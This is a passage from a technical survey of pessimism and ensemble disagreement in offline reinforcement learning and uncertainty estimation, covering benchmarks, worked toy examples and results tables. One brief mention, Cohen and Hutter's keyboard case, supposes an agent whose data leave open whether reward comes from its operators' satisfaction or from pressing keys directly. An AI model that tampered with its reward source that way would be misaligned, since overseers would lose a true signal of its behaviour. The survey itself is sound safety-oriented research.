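3. Keep the k = 5 models with the lowest q_i and give each a weight proportional to exp(−q_i/κ), where κ is 0.33 by default.
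4. Use the weighted average as the value of the next state.

If the five lowest values are 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the model that predicts 0 gets 72% of the weight and the average is 0.21, compared with 0.62 under equal weighting. One model that predicts ruin therefore has a strong influence, as long as the values are on this scale. The exponential weights depend on the units of reward, so the same κ gives almost the minimum if values run into the hundreds.

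PhyB ranks the models again for every state and action, so the worst case can use model 3 at one step and model 7 at the next. Suppose model 3 predicts a reward of 0 for the first of two actions and 1 for the second, and model 7 predicts the reverse. Each model predicts a total reward of 1, but the step-by-step minimum gives 0. Ranking at each step can therefore be more cautious than taking the minimum over complete models, though it still cannot add a prediction that no model in the ensemble makes.

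Lin and colleagues prove that their objective is a lower bound on the true return if the true model is almost certainly among the sampled ones. They consider this assumption realistic when the data have sufficient coverage and the pool is large. The assumption is hard to accept for an action with no data, because nothing in training favours the true model over a false one.

With the default settings, PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets. PMDB, an earlier method that concentrates on models around one chosen rank (Guo and colleagues, 2022), averaged 88.2, and MOReL averaged 65.1. Over the twelve datasets that most papers report, the same results average 81.7 for PhyB, 79.9 for PMDB and 64.3 for MOReL. MOPO averages 70.3 on those twelve.

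More pessimism did not reliably raise scores. On the three medium-expert datasets, PhyB scored 119.9, 118.0 and 113.9 when it drew five models and kept all five, but 112.6, 108.2 and 106.4 when it drew twelve and kept the lowest five. Lin and colleagues say poorer data need a smaller κ, which makes the method more pessimistic, but their results are mixed. On the random data, a smaller κ raised the half-cheetah score by 3% and lowered the walker score by 5%. A designer who tuned N and k on these datasets would choose far less caution than is needed to guard against a ruin hypothesis of small weight.

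### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

An agent that learns by acting has to explore, and pessimism about reward discourages exploration. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, separate the two aims. Their agent, LAMBDA, receives a reward and also a cost, a signal that counts unsafe events such as hitting an obstacle. It solves

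max_π max_{m ∈ P} J(π, m) subject to max_{m ∈ P} J_c(π, m) ≤ d

where J_c is the expected total cost, d is the limit that the designer allows, and P is the set of plausible models. In practice P is five draws from an approximate posterior called SWAG, a normal distribution fitted to the weights that training passes through. For each policy, LAMBDA takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate among the five, and the two may come from different draws.

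Using the highest cost forecast is the same worst-case rule as taking the minimum over an ensemble. Using the highest reward forecast is the opposite, so the only protection comes from what the designer defines as a cost. If the designer of the two-button machine assigns a cost to breaking it and one of the five draws is world C, the cost forecast prevents the agent from pressing red. Without that cost, ruin appears only as missing reward. The agent then uses the highest reward forecast, which is 1.0 if any draw is A, and presses red.

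As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on SG6, six simulated navigation and pushing tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. It was the only agent whose final policy met the cost limit in all six, though it failed to learn the box-pushing task. It trained for one or two million steps, while the model-free methods in the comparison trained for ten million, or a hundred million on the hardest task. A version that averaged the five models instead of taking the highest estimates found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. During training, however, LAMBDA accumulated about as much cost as the baseline, and As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the limits during learning.

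| Rule | Worlds over which it takes the worst case | Main difference from the credible set |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's penalty | The learned model, with reward lower by up to λu at every step | The loss per step has a limit, and u measures predicted noise |
| MOReL's halt state | The learned model, with a bad ending wherever disagreement passes a threshold | It covers one event, which the ensemble's disagreement defines |
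| Minimum over N models | The N trained models | It contains a model that predicts ruin only by chance |
| k-th lowest of N | The models left after removing the k − 1 worst for the policy | It discards models for predicting the worst |
| PhyB | A weighted mixture of the lowest k models, chosen again at each step | It dilutes the worst prediction and can combine models that contradict each other |
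| LAMBDA | Five posterior draws, for costs only | It takes the best case for reward |

### A penalty on a walking robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. (Hutter here is the roboticist Marco Hutter, not Cohen's co-author Marcus Hutter.) The world-model has a shared recurrent network with five output heads, and u is the variance of the heads' mean predictions, so it measures disagreement rather than noise. In long imagined rollouts, u rose with the model's prediction error.

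Li and colleagues found that a λ of 1.0 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but on the real dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still. The penalised method also outperformed versions without a penalty on a simulated robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot, most clearly in the two walking tasks.

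Li and colleagues then recorded about an hour of data (180,000 steps) on the physical robot and deployed a policy, which they describe as the first walking policy trained entirely on offline data through a learned model. They show the result on video but give no score. The recorded controller was an expert that never fell or collided, so no head had data on what a fall does. The penalty discouraged the policy from leaving the recorded behaviour, but they report that this alone was not enough for fully stable learning. The real recordings also lacked labels for foot contact, and they describe adding simulator data as the remedy.

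Li and colleagues found the right λ by running the policies and seeing which failed. Benchmark studies do much the same. Ni and colleagues, for instance, tune two settings for each dataset based on how the policy performs in the true environment, report the best result, and describe this as common practice. An agent that must be safe the first time it acts cannot choose its λ this way.

The best λ also depends on the task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained offline with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the later task matched the one in the data, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. Its proposed solution is to keep a pool of policies and let the agent choose among them as it acts, which is possible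 only where a bad choice does no lasting harm.

### One shared target or one target per member

Many methods apply the minimum to value networks instead of world-models. A value network Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows action a in state s. Training moves it towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

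A shared pessimistic target trains all N value networks toward the same value, r + γ·min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′)). With independent targets, each network n uses its own estimate, r + γ·Q_n(s′, π(s′)), and the agent takes the minimum across networks only when it chooses its policy.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) that members trained on the shared target can become optimistic, even though that target looks safer because it includes pessimism at every step. Networks extrapolate, so a lower target in one place can raise the prediction in another.

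For example, an agent might control a dial with a continuous range of settings. In the data, setting 0 gives no reward and leads to an unfamiliar state, which the five ensemble members value at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Setting 1 gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. Future rewards are not discounted, and each member's value estimate is a straight line through its values at these two settings. The policy could now choose setting 1.5, which nobody has tried.

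| Target for setting 0 | Members' values for setting 0 | Members' values for setting 1.5 | Minimum at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the members | 0.5 for all | 0.65 for all | 0.65 |
| Shared minimum | 0.2 for all | 0.80 for all | 0.80 |
| Independent | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using the shared minimum as the target lowers the left end of every member's line, which tilts the right end up. The estimate for setting 1.5 is then higher than it would be with no pessimism. The shared target also removes the disagreement, because every member fits the same two points. With independent targets, each member's estimate for setting 1.5 depends on its own estimate for the unfamiliar state, so the members still disagree and their minimum is cautious.

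In the example, the shared target does harm because setting 1.5 lies beyond the data on one side and the lowered value is on the other side. When a network's predictions for neighbouring inputs rise and fall together, lowering the target for one lowers the predictions for both. Several successful methods use shared minimum targets, including EDAC (An and colleagues, 2021), which also adds a term to keep its members diverse.

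### The edge-of-reach result

If penalties work by protecting the policy from errors in the model, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, keeping everything else the same, including the short rollouts from states in the dataset. Every uncertainty penalty is then zero, so all the penalty methods reduce to the same procedure. The table gives MOBILE's scores with the learned model and with the true one.

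| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
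| Walker medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Scores fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets but barely changed on two of the half-cheetah datasets. Sims and colleagues attribute the drop to states that a rollout can reach only at its last step, which they call edge-of-reach states. Training uses the value of such a state in the target for the state before it but never corrects that value, because the state appears only as s′ and never as s. The policy then learns to head for whichever of these states has the most overestimated value. An error of size ε at the end of a k-step rollout adds γ^(k−t)·ε to the value at step t, so with k = 5 and γ = 0.99 about 96% of the error reaches step 1.

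Three more results support this account. On one walker dataset, value estimates grew beyond 10^10, which would require rewards of about 10^8 per step, while the rewards in the learned model stayed below 10 and close to the true ones. In a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, the same procedure failed in the same way, and inserting the correct values at 0.4% of the states fixed it. RAVL, Sims and colleagues' method, has no penalty on the model. It trains ten value networks (thirty on one dataset) with a shared minimum target, and it scored well with both the true dynamics and the learned model.

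"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" concludes that penalties on model uncertainty have mostly been correcting edge-of-reach values by accident. In support, it reports correlations between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value networks of 0.49 on hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on walker medium-expert and 0.27 on half-cheetah medium. These are modest. Even at the highest, the two quantities share less than a quarter of their variance, and a correlation cannot show which problem the penalty solved. The test that replaces the learned model with the true dynamics is stronger evidence. It shows that short rollouts break value learning when nothing restrains the values, but it does not show that model errors are harmless.

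Sims and colleagues say that learned models are highly accurate on the main benchmarks, but that other environments may have both problems. On a version of the benchmark where the agent sees only images, they kept a penalty on the models' disagreement because it improved RAVL's results. The walking robot's results also suggest model error. When λ was too small, its policy earned high rewards in the learned model but failed on the real dynamics, as one would expect if it were exploiting the model's errors.

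Given this result, a high benchmark score for a penalty method shows that the method stabilised training, possibly by keeping the policy away from the ends of rollouts. It is weak evidence that the penalty represents the set of plausible worlds a pessimistic agent needs.

### When averaging is enough

Ni and colleagues accept the edge-of-reach analysis and draw a different practical lesson from it. Over a rollout of H steps, the target for the first step is

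r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q(s_H, π(s_H))

Only the last term depends on the value network's estimate at the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 at a rollout length of H = 5, 0.53 at H = 64 and 0.006 at H = 512. Long rollouts therefore limit overestimation without any penalty, if the model stays accurate throughout.

NEUBAY trains 100 models and maximises the average return over them. It keeps one model for the whole of each rollout and gives the policy a memory, so that the policy can infer from experience which model fits. It uses disagreement only to end a rollout, when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found on the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold, but it gives the policy a low reward there, whereas NEUBAY uses the value network to estimate the rest of the return.

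Rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, about the same as MOBILE's 80.0 and below the best conservative method's 83.6. Stopping rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum cut the average to 22.5, and using 5 models instead of 100 cut it to 65.9. Adding a penalty back made little difference when its weight λ was small (79.8 and 80.4) but lowered the average to 57.4 when λ was 5.

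Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data and 5 of the 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. On hopper medium, one of the narrow datasets, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Averaging did best where the recorded behaviour left room for improvement and the data were varied enough for the models to learn the environment.

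A two-armed bandit illustrates the argument for averaging. The data contain only pulls of arm 0, which pays 1 half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always chooses arm 0. The averaging agent tries arm 1 a few times at the start and then keeps whichever arm is better. It gains much more when arm 1 is better than it loses when arm 1 is worse.

This works because a bad pull wastes only one pull. In the toy world C, however, a single red press ends all later reward. An agent that averages over the toy worlds still presses red. Memory does not help, because by the time the agent can tell it is in world C, the reward has already stopped.

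## How well disagreement flags unfamiliar inputs

In the toy world C, one press of red ends all reward, so a warning helps only if it comes before the press. An ensemble can provide this warning if its members disagree more about red than about green, or if at least one member predicts a value for red as low as the true one. Researchers test these two properties separately, and a method can have one without the other.

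### Ranking and coverage

Ranking tests compare uncertainty scores, such as an ensemble's disagreement, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every unfamiliar input scores above every familiar one.

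Coverage is how often the range of the ensemble members' predictions contains the true value. Researchers can measure it only where they know the true value, whereas a ranking test needs only a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a machine has four buttons, and the agent has pressed green and blue many times but never red or black. A five-member ensemble predicts, for each button, the value of always pressing it.

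| Button | In the data | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Blue | Yes | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Red | No | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Black | No | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The ensemble members' predictions span a wider range for the unfamiliar buttons, red and black, than for the familiar ones, green and blue, so disagreement flags unfamiliar buttons with an AUROC of 1. But the true values of both unfamiliar buttons lie outside those ranges. A pessimist picks the button whose lowest prediction is highest. That button is red, at 0.80, and pressing it ends all reward.

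If we add a sixth member that copies one of the others, except that it predicts 0 for red, the AUROC is still 1, but the pessimist presses green. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would also stay the same if every range were a hundred times narrower.

A pessimist needs only the lower half of coverage, meaning that at least one member's prediction is at or below the true value. Cohen and Hutter's credible set has this property for every policy at once whenever it contains the true environment. Including a member that predicts 0 for every button would also guarantee the property, but every pessimistic value would then be 0 and the agent would always call its mentor.

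Ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones can be enough for an agent that stops or asks for help when disagreement passes a threshold, as in MOReL's halt state. Such an agent uses only the fact that the ensemble members differ, not the values they predict. It still has to choose the threshold without knowing which unfamiliar inputs it will meet.

### Strange inputs and unsettled consequences

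An input can be unfamiliar because it looks unlike the training data, as a photograph covered in digital noise does, although a person may see at once that it shows a cat. An input can also look ordinary while the data leave its consequences open. In Cohen and Hutter's keyboard case, the agent's arm may have reached for a thousand objects before it reaches for the keyboard, so the camera image looks normal. But the data don't show whether reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on the keys pressed.

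A method that detects unusual inputs would flag the noisy photograph but miss the keyboard. It would also miss the hundredth green press in a world where reward ends there, because that press looks exactly like the ninety-ninth. Disagreement could in principle flag both the keyboard and the hundredth press, but only if different ensemble members have learned the rival hypotheses.

The toy's red button is unfamiliar in both ways, since nobody has pressed it and nobody knows what it does. Most experiments use inputs that only look strange, partly because such inputs are easy to collect.

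### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), an early large comparison, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks with several methods. They tested the classifiers on increasingly shifted data, such as photographs with five levels of blur or noise, and mainly measured accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it predicts with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best under shift on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

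Corruption of this kind makes a picture look strange without changing the right answer. The results therefore show that ensembles cope relatively well with such changes, but do not test whether any member would predict correctly if the right answer changed.

The benchmark Hofman and colleagues published in 2026 is a ranking test. Its familiar pictures come from ImageNet or CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the "near" unfamiliar sets contain objects that resemble the training classes but don't belong to them, and the "far" sets contain textures and photographs of wild species. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, which has different kinds of objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits and house numbers. The table gives the AUROC of each method's epistemic uncertainty score, averaged over three runs.

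| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
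| Sub-ensemble (shared trunk) | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| DDU (one network) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

Deep ensembles beat the single network in every column, but by only 0.006 on the near ImageNet sets. The ImageNet networks start from pretrained weights, which may have limited how much the ensemble members differ. Dropout scores within 0.005 of the single network on ImageNet and below it on CIFAR-10. The credal wrapper, which uses the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble gives each class, has the best scores in the table.

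Sub-ensembles resemble bootstrapped heads because their members share most of their layers. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among those members is no better than chance at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If an agent uses several heads on one trunk to save computation, their disagreement may therefore fail even to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

DDU uses the features of a single network to estimate how densely the training data fill the region around a picture. It matches the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 but does much worse on the near ImageNet sets. Since a density estimate can do well on this test without a set of rival hypotheses, an ensemble's success on it is weak evidence that the ensemble contains such a set.

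Suppose that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures have normal distributions with equal spread, and that the designer lets 5% of familiar pictures trigger an alarm. The deep ensemble's ImageNet AUROC of 0.820 then means that its alarm catches about 36% of unfamiliar pictures, so an agent that relied on it would miss almost two in three. The single network's 0.779 gives 29%, and the table's best AUROC, 0.952, gives 76%.

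How disagreement is measured also matters. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the mutual-information score with one based on whether members pick different classes, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.901 to 0.799 for the deep ensemble and from 0.838 to 0.608 for dropout. They attribute the drop to the new score being zero whenever all members agree on the most likely class, as they do for most inputs, familiar or not. Members usually pick the same class even for a picture that fits none of the available classes, so the mutual-information score detects only differences in how confident they are.

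This result is discouraging for an agent that chooses actions, because if the members' probabilities differ slightly but they all rank the same action first, the minimum over members will often rank it first too.

#### Is disagreement responsible for the gain?

Abe and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles of image classifiers with single, larger networks to test whether ensembles have any advantage on unfamiliar data beyond their accuracy. For both, accuracy on familiar data largely predicted performance on shifted data, and a larger network could reproduce the ensemble's gains. The members' diversity contributed little to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, however they measured it. Where an ensemble's members disagreed more, a larger single network also tended to improve.

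The 2026 benchmark does not resolve this objection, because its single network is the same size as one ensemble member. Its deep ensemble may rank unfamiliar pictures better simply because it is a better classifier. That is no drawback for a practitioner who wants good probabilities, but it undermines the argument that an ensemble is valuable to a pessimist because its members represent different possibilities.

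### Does the range contain the truth?

Coverage is hard to measure on the unfamiliar pictures above, because a photograph of an object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no true probability distribution over those classes for the ensemble's range to contain. Hofman and colleagues measured coverage on three other datasets, in which several people had labelled every picture. They treated the annotators' votes as the true distribution and checked whether it lay within the set that a ten-member ensemble produced. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so this tested coverage only on familiar data.

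In the table, the set contains a picture's true distribution if each class's share of the votes lies between the lowest and highest probabilities the set allows for that class, or at most 0.005 outside that range. The width is the average gap between those two probabilities.

| Method | Mouse bone: coverage (width) | MRI quality: coverage (width) | Coloured shapes: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
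| Credal ensembling | 3.6% (0.12) | 26.7% (0.13) | 30.5% (0.12) |
| Credal wrapper | 2.9% (0.14) | 23.3% (0.13) | 29.6% (0.12) |
| Relative likelihood | 4.5% (0.16) | 83.3% (0.67) | 8.4% (0.09) |

The credal wrapper, which ranked unfamiliar pictures best, has the lowest coverage on two of the three datasets. The ranking and coverage results come from different pictures and differently trained networks, so the comparison does not show both properties for one model. It does show that a high AUROC is a poor guide to coverage.

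If the truth behaved like one more draw from the exact posterior, the range of ten such draws would contain any single probability 9 times out of 11. The mouse-bone pictures have three classes, so all three probabilities would be in range at least 45% of the time, but the measured coverage is below 5%. For credal ensembling, the average prediction misses each class's share of the votes by about 0.15, which is more than the width of the average range.

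Part of this gap comes from noise in the annotators' votes. With about fifteen votes per picture, the vote share of a class that annotators choose half the time has a standard error of 0.13, so the "true" distribution is uncertain. When the votes are unanimous, the test also requires at least one member to give that class a probability of 0.995 or more. The figures therefore probably understate how often the sets contain the real probabilities.

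The MRI result for the relative-likelihood method shows that higher coverage can require very wide sets. The method's sets contain the truth five times in six, but they allow each probability to vary by 0.67 on average. A pessimist using them would rarely do worse than it expected, but it would also seldom find an action worth taking.

### Near-exact Bayesian networks under shift

Ensembles, dropout and variational networks may do badly because they approximate the posterior badly. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this possibility in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). Using 512 specialised processors, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow simulation method that D'Angelo and Henning applied to small problems, on modern networks with full training sets. Gillis and Trappenberg treat such studies as the reference for judging approximations, and add that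 those that need less computation often differ from it substantially.

On ordinary test data, the near-exact Bayesian networks were more accurate than deep ensembles and networks trained the standard way. On corrupted images, this closer approximation to the posterior gave worse predictions, in many cases worse than those of a single standard network.

A second paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explains why. In pictures of handwritten digits, the pixels near the corners are always black, which the network receives as zeros. The weights on those pixels therefore have no effect on the training error, and their posterior equals their prior. If a corruption then lights the pixels, each posterior sample multiplies them by random weights. With 100 such pixels, each set to 1, and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1,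 the input to a hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training with weight decay moves the same weights to zero, so lighting the pixels has no effect.

The slope b in the two-button regression is such a weight. The exact posterior therefore remains uncertain about red's value, while an ensemble with weight decay assigns red exactly the same value as green.

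Which of these is better depends on what red does. If red is only a new coat of paint on a green button, weight decay is right and the posterior's uncertainty is noise. If red ends all reward, the posterior at least keeps some uncertainty, while the ensemble has none. Tests on corrupted pictures cover only the first case, because blurring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label. They therefore favor models that treat unfamiliar features as irrelevant.

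The second paper proposes a prior that gives weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which makes Bayesian networks more robust to many corruptions. For the button machine, the same prior would give b almost no variance and so remove the agent's doubt about red. A prior chosen for accuracy under harmless corruption can therefore make a pessimistic agent less cautious.

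The tests under shift scored the average of the samples, not the lowest prediction, so their poor results neither refute nor support pessimism. Random weights on unseen pixels produce random errors, and nothing ensures that these errors include the outcome a cautious agent should fear.

### Models that agree on the test set and differ elsewhere

Inputs written in ordinary language can still have unsettled consequences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and in the order of the training examples.

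Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the usual test set. It ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that differ only in a swap of subject and object, for example when asked whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

The sentences are simple English and would not look strange to a detector of unusual inputs, but the training data had left open which rule to apply. A model that mostly checks whether two sentences share their words does well on ordinary examples, and so does one that follows the grammar. Ensemble members that differ in this way would disagree on these sentences, which would flag a question the data had not settled. This is the strongest evidence in favour of ensembles for a pessimist, because it concerns rival hypotheses rather than strange inputs.

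The runs also shared errors. Even the best of the hundred was wrong on a third of the swapped sentences, and five runs from the bottom of the range would have agreed on the wrong answer almost every time. Whether an ensemble flags these sentences therefore depends on which runs it contains. These runs differed widely even though models that share pretraining disagree little on average, so an average over ordinary text can hide large differences on a particular kind of sentence.

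Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, describe the general problem as underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data and the learning method's built-in preferences influence which one training finds. They recorded the same sections of prostate tissue in infrared and, after staining, in ordinary colour, and trained networks on each set of pictures to detect tumours. The infrared pictures contain more chemical information, and a network could reconstruct the stained picture from the infrared one more reliably than the reverse. Even so, the infrared classifiers had a test accuracy of 76.4%, against 83.9% for those trained on the stained pictures.

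The infrared networks relied on the overall spectrum and made little use of the arrangement of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues replaced each image with its average spectrum and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

They also tested eleven ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty from one network. For each, they discarded the most uncertain test pictures and measured how well the remaining predictions were calibrated. The infrared networks did worse with all eleven. Oh and colleagues suggest that the difficult cases have similar colours but differ in subtle structures, such as the shape of glands. A network that hardly uses structure represents such a picture much like a familiar one and remains overconfident.

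None of the eleven methods was an ensemble, so the study does not measure disagreement. The failure would probably carry over to ensembles whose members all ignore structure, since they would have little basis for disagreeing about a structural change. Infrared networks trained on different groups of patients had less similar internal representations than the stained-picture networks, so an ensemble of them might disagree for other reasons, but not necessarily on the unfamiliar pictures it needs to flag.

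### Learned dynamics models away from the data

For an agent, disagreement is most usefully compared with the model's actual error in predicting what happens next. Lin and colleagues write that the two are typically highly correlated outside the training data. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the relation on the simulated half-cheetah and hopper from D4RL, using the simulator to find the true next state.

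In their "transfer" test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on data from one policy and evaluated it on data from other policies. They also ran a harder test that used the model's own mistakes. They trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty, kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns, and replayed these policies' imagined steps in the simulator.

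The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets. A value of 1 means both rank all steps in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | Half-cheetah, replayed | Hopper, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
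| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One member against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties rank errors well on other policies' data. If the ranks behave like those of jointly normal variables, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that, of two random steps, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 81% of the time. At 0.61, this falls to about 72%. Lu and colleagues conclude from the half-cheetah results that penalties still need to get better at catching the errors that arise when a policy trains inside the model.

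The last two penalties also compare members, but through their predicted probability distributions. Lu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the sensitivity of these distributions. So disagreement within the same ensemble can be informative or nearly useless, depending on how it is measured.

MOPO's penalty ignores disagreement between ensemble members, yet it does almost as well as the distance between them. The ensemble standard deviation mixes disagreement with predicted noise. The correlations therefore give little reason to credit disagreement in particular.

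Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties follow model error more closely than distance from the data, and that some inputs far from the data get very low uncertainty. This is an advantage over a detector that flags every unfamiliar input, provided that the model predicts those distant inputs correctly. In these simulators it often can, because the same laws of motion hold everywhere. The experiment tests unfamiliar states whose consequences follow from familiar physics, which is not the case in a world where one action ends all reward.

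All these figures measure only ordering. The linear correlations, which are also sensitive to size, are lower. For the ensemble standard deviation they range from 0.52 to 0.64, so a linear function of the penalty explains 27% to 41% of the variation in squared error. None of the figures measures how often the true next state lies within the members' range.

In a later preprint, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the spread between ensemble members bounds the error in regions that the data support but may become unreliable outside them. Their method therefore cuts a rollout short when a separate score, the energy, indicates that the predicted transition is implausible, and penalises disagreement only in the transitions that remain.

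The support for this division is indirect. On held-out half-cheetah data, with noise added to some inputs, the energy score correlated with prediction error at 0.79. Fang and colleagues did not report that correlation for ensemble spread on the same data, so the test cannot show that energy is the better guide. In their ablations, removing the energy cut-off lowered benchmark scores less than removing the penalty did. The preprint is also unfinished, with a placeholder where its conclusion should give the size of the improvement.

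A small example from Fang and colleagues shows how ensemble members could agree and be wrong even near the data. With the action fixed at 0, the next state is −1 if the current state is −0.5 or lower, and 1 if it is slightly higher. A network trained on squared error smooths the jump and predicts values near 0, which do not occur on either side. Fang and colleagues used the example to compare types of model, not ensembles. But if five networks smooth the jump in the same way, they will agree on a next state that cannot occur, and the range of their predictions will include neither −1 nor 1.

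### Avoiding catastrophes in new environments

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether ensembles and dropout prevent disasters. They trained agents on a limited number of environments, then gave them one attempt at each new environment, with no further learning.

The simpler environments are 5 × 5 grids with one goal cell, worth +1, and one lava cell, worth −1. Stepping on the lava counts as a catastrophe, while running out of time after fifty steps counts as an acceptable failure. In one version the agent sees the whole grid, and in the other it has to uncover the map through a 3 × 3 window.

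An ordinary DQN agent trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava in new ones. Kenton and colleagues compared it with agents that used dropout, an average or majority vote of nine independently trained networks, or a separate classifier that blocked dangerous actions. Most of these alternatives reduced catastrophes. In one grid they examined, one of the nine networks would have stepped into the lava, but the average avoided it.

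The blocker learned from every recorded pair of state and action, labelled with whether a catastrophe had followed. The agent with the blocker stepped into lava in a smaller share of new grids than the plain agent, but with more than 100 training grids it also solved fewer new grids. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over lava to reach a coin. The researchers trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents by majority vote or averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Dropout did worse than the ordinary agent, whether it was used only during training or also left on afterward to sample several predictions.

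The two games differ in timing. In the grid, a bad step puts the agent in lava immediately. In CoinRun, the character jumps and lands in lava several steps later, and it can't avoid the lava once it is in the air.

Kenton and colleagues then asked whether the ensemble could call for human help. They computed

U = α·μ + β·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates, and tested how well U predicted a catastrophe within a given number of steps. This is a ranking test on 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels and a window of one step, including σ gave better predictions than the mean alone. The benefit was smaller for a window of ten steps and for agents that had trained on more levels.

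The ensemble's spread was therefore most useful one step before the disaster, when the character was probably already in the air. A human who took over the same controls then could not have prevented the fall. To allow intervention, the warning would have to come before the jump, when prediction in the experiment was harder and σ contributed less.

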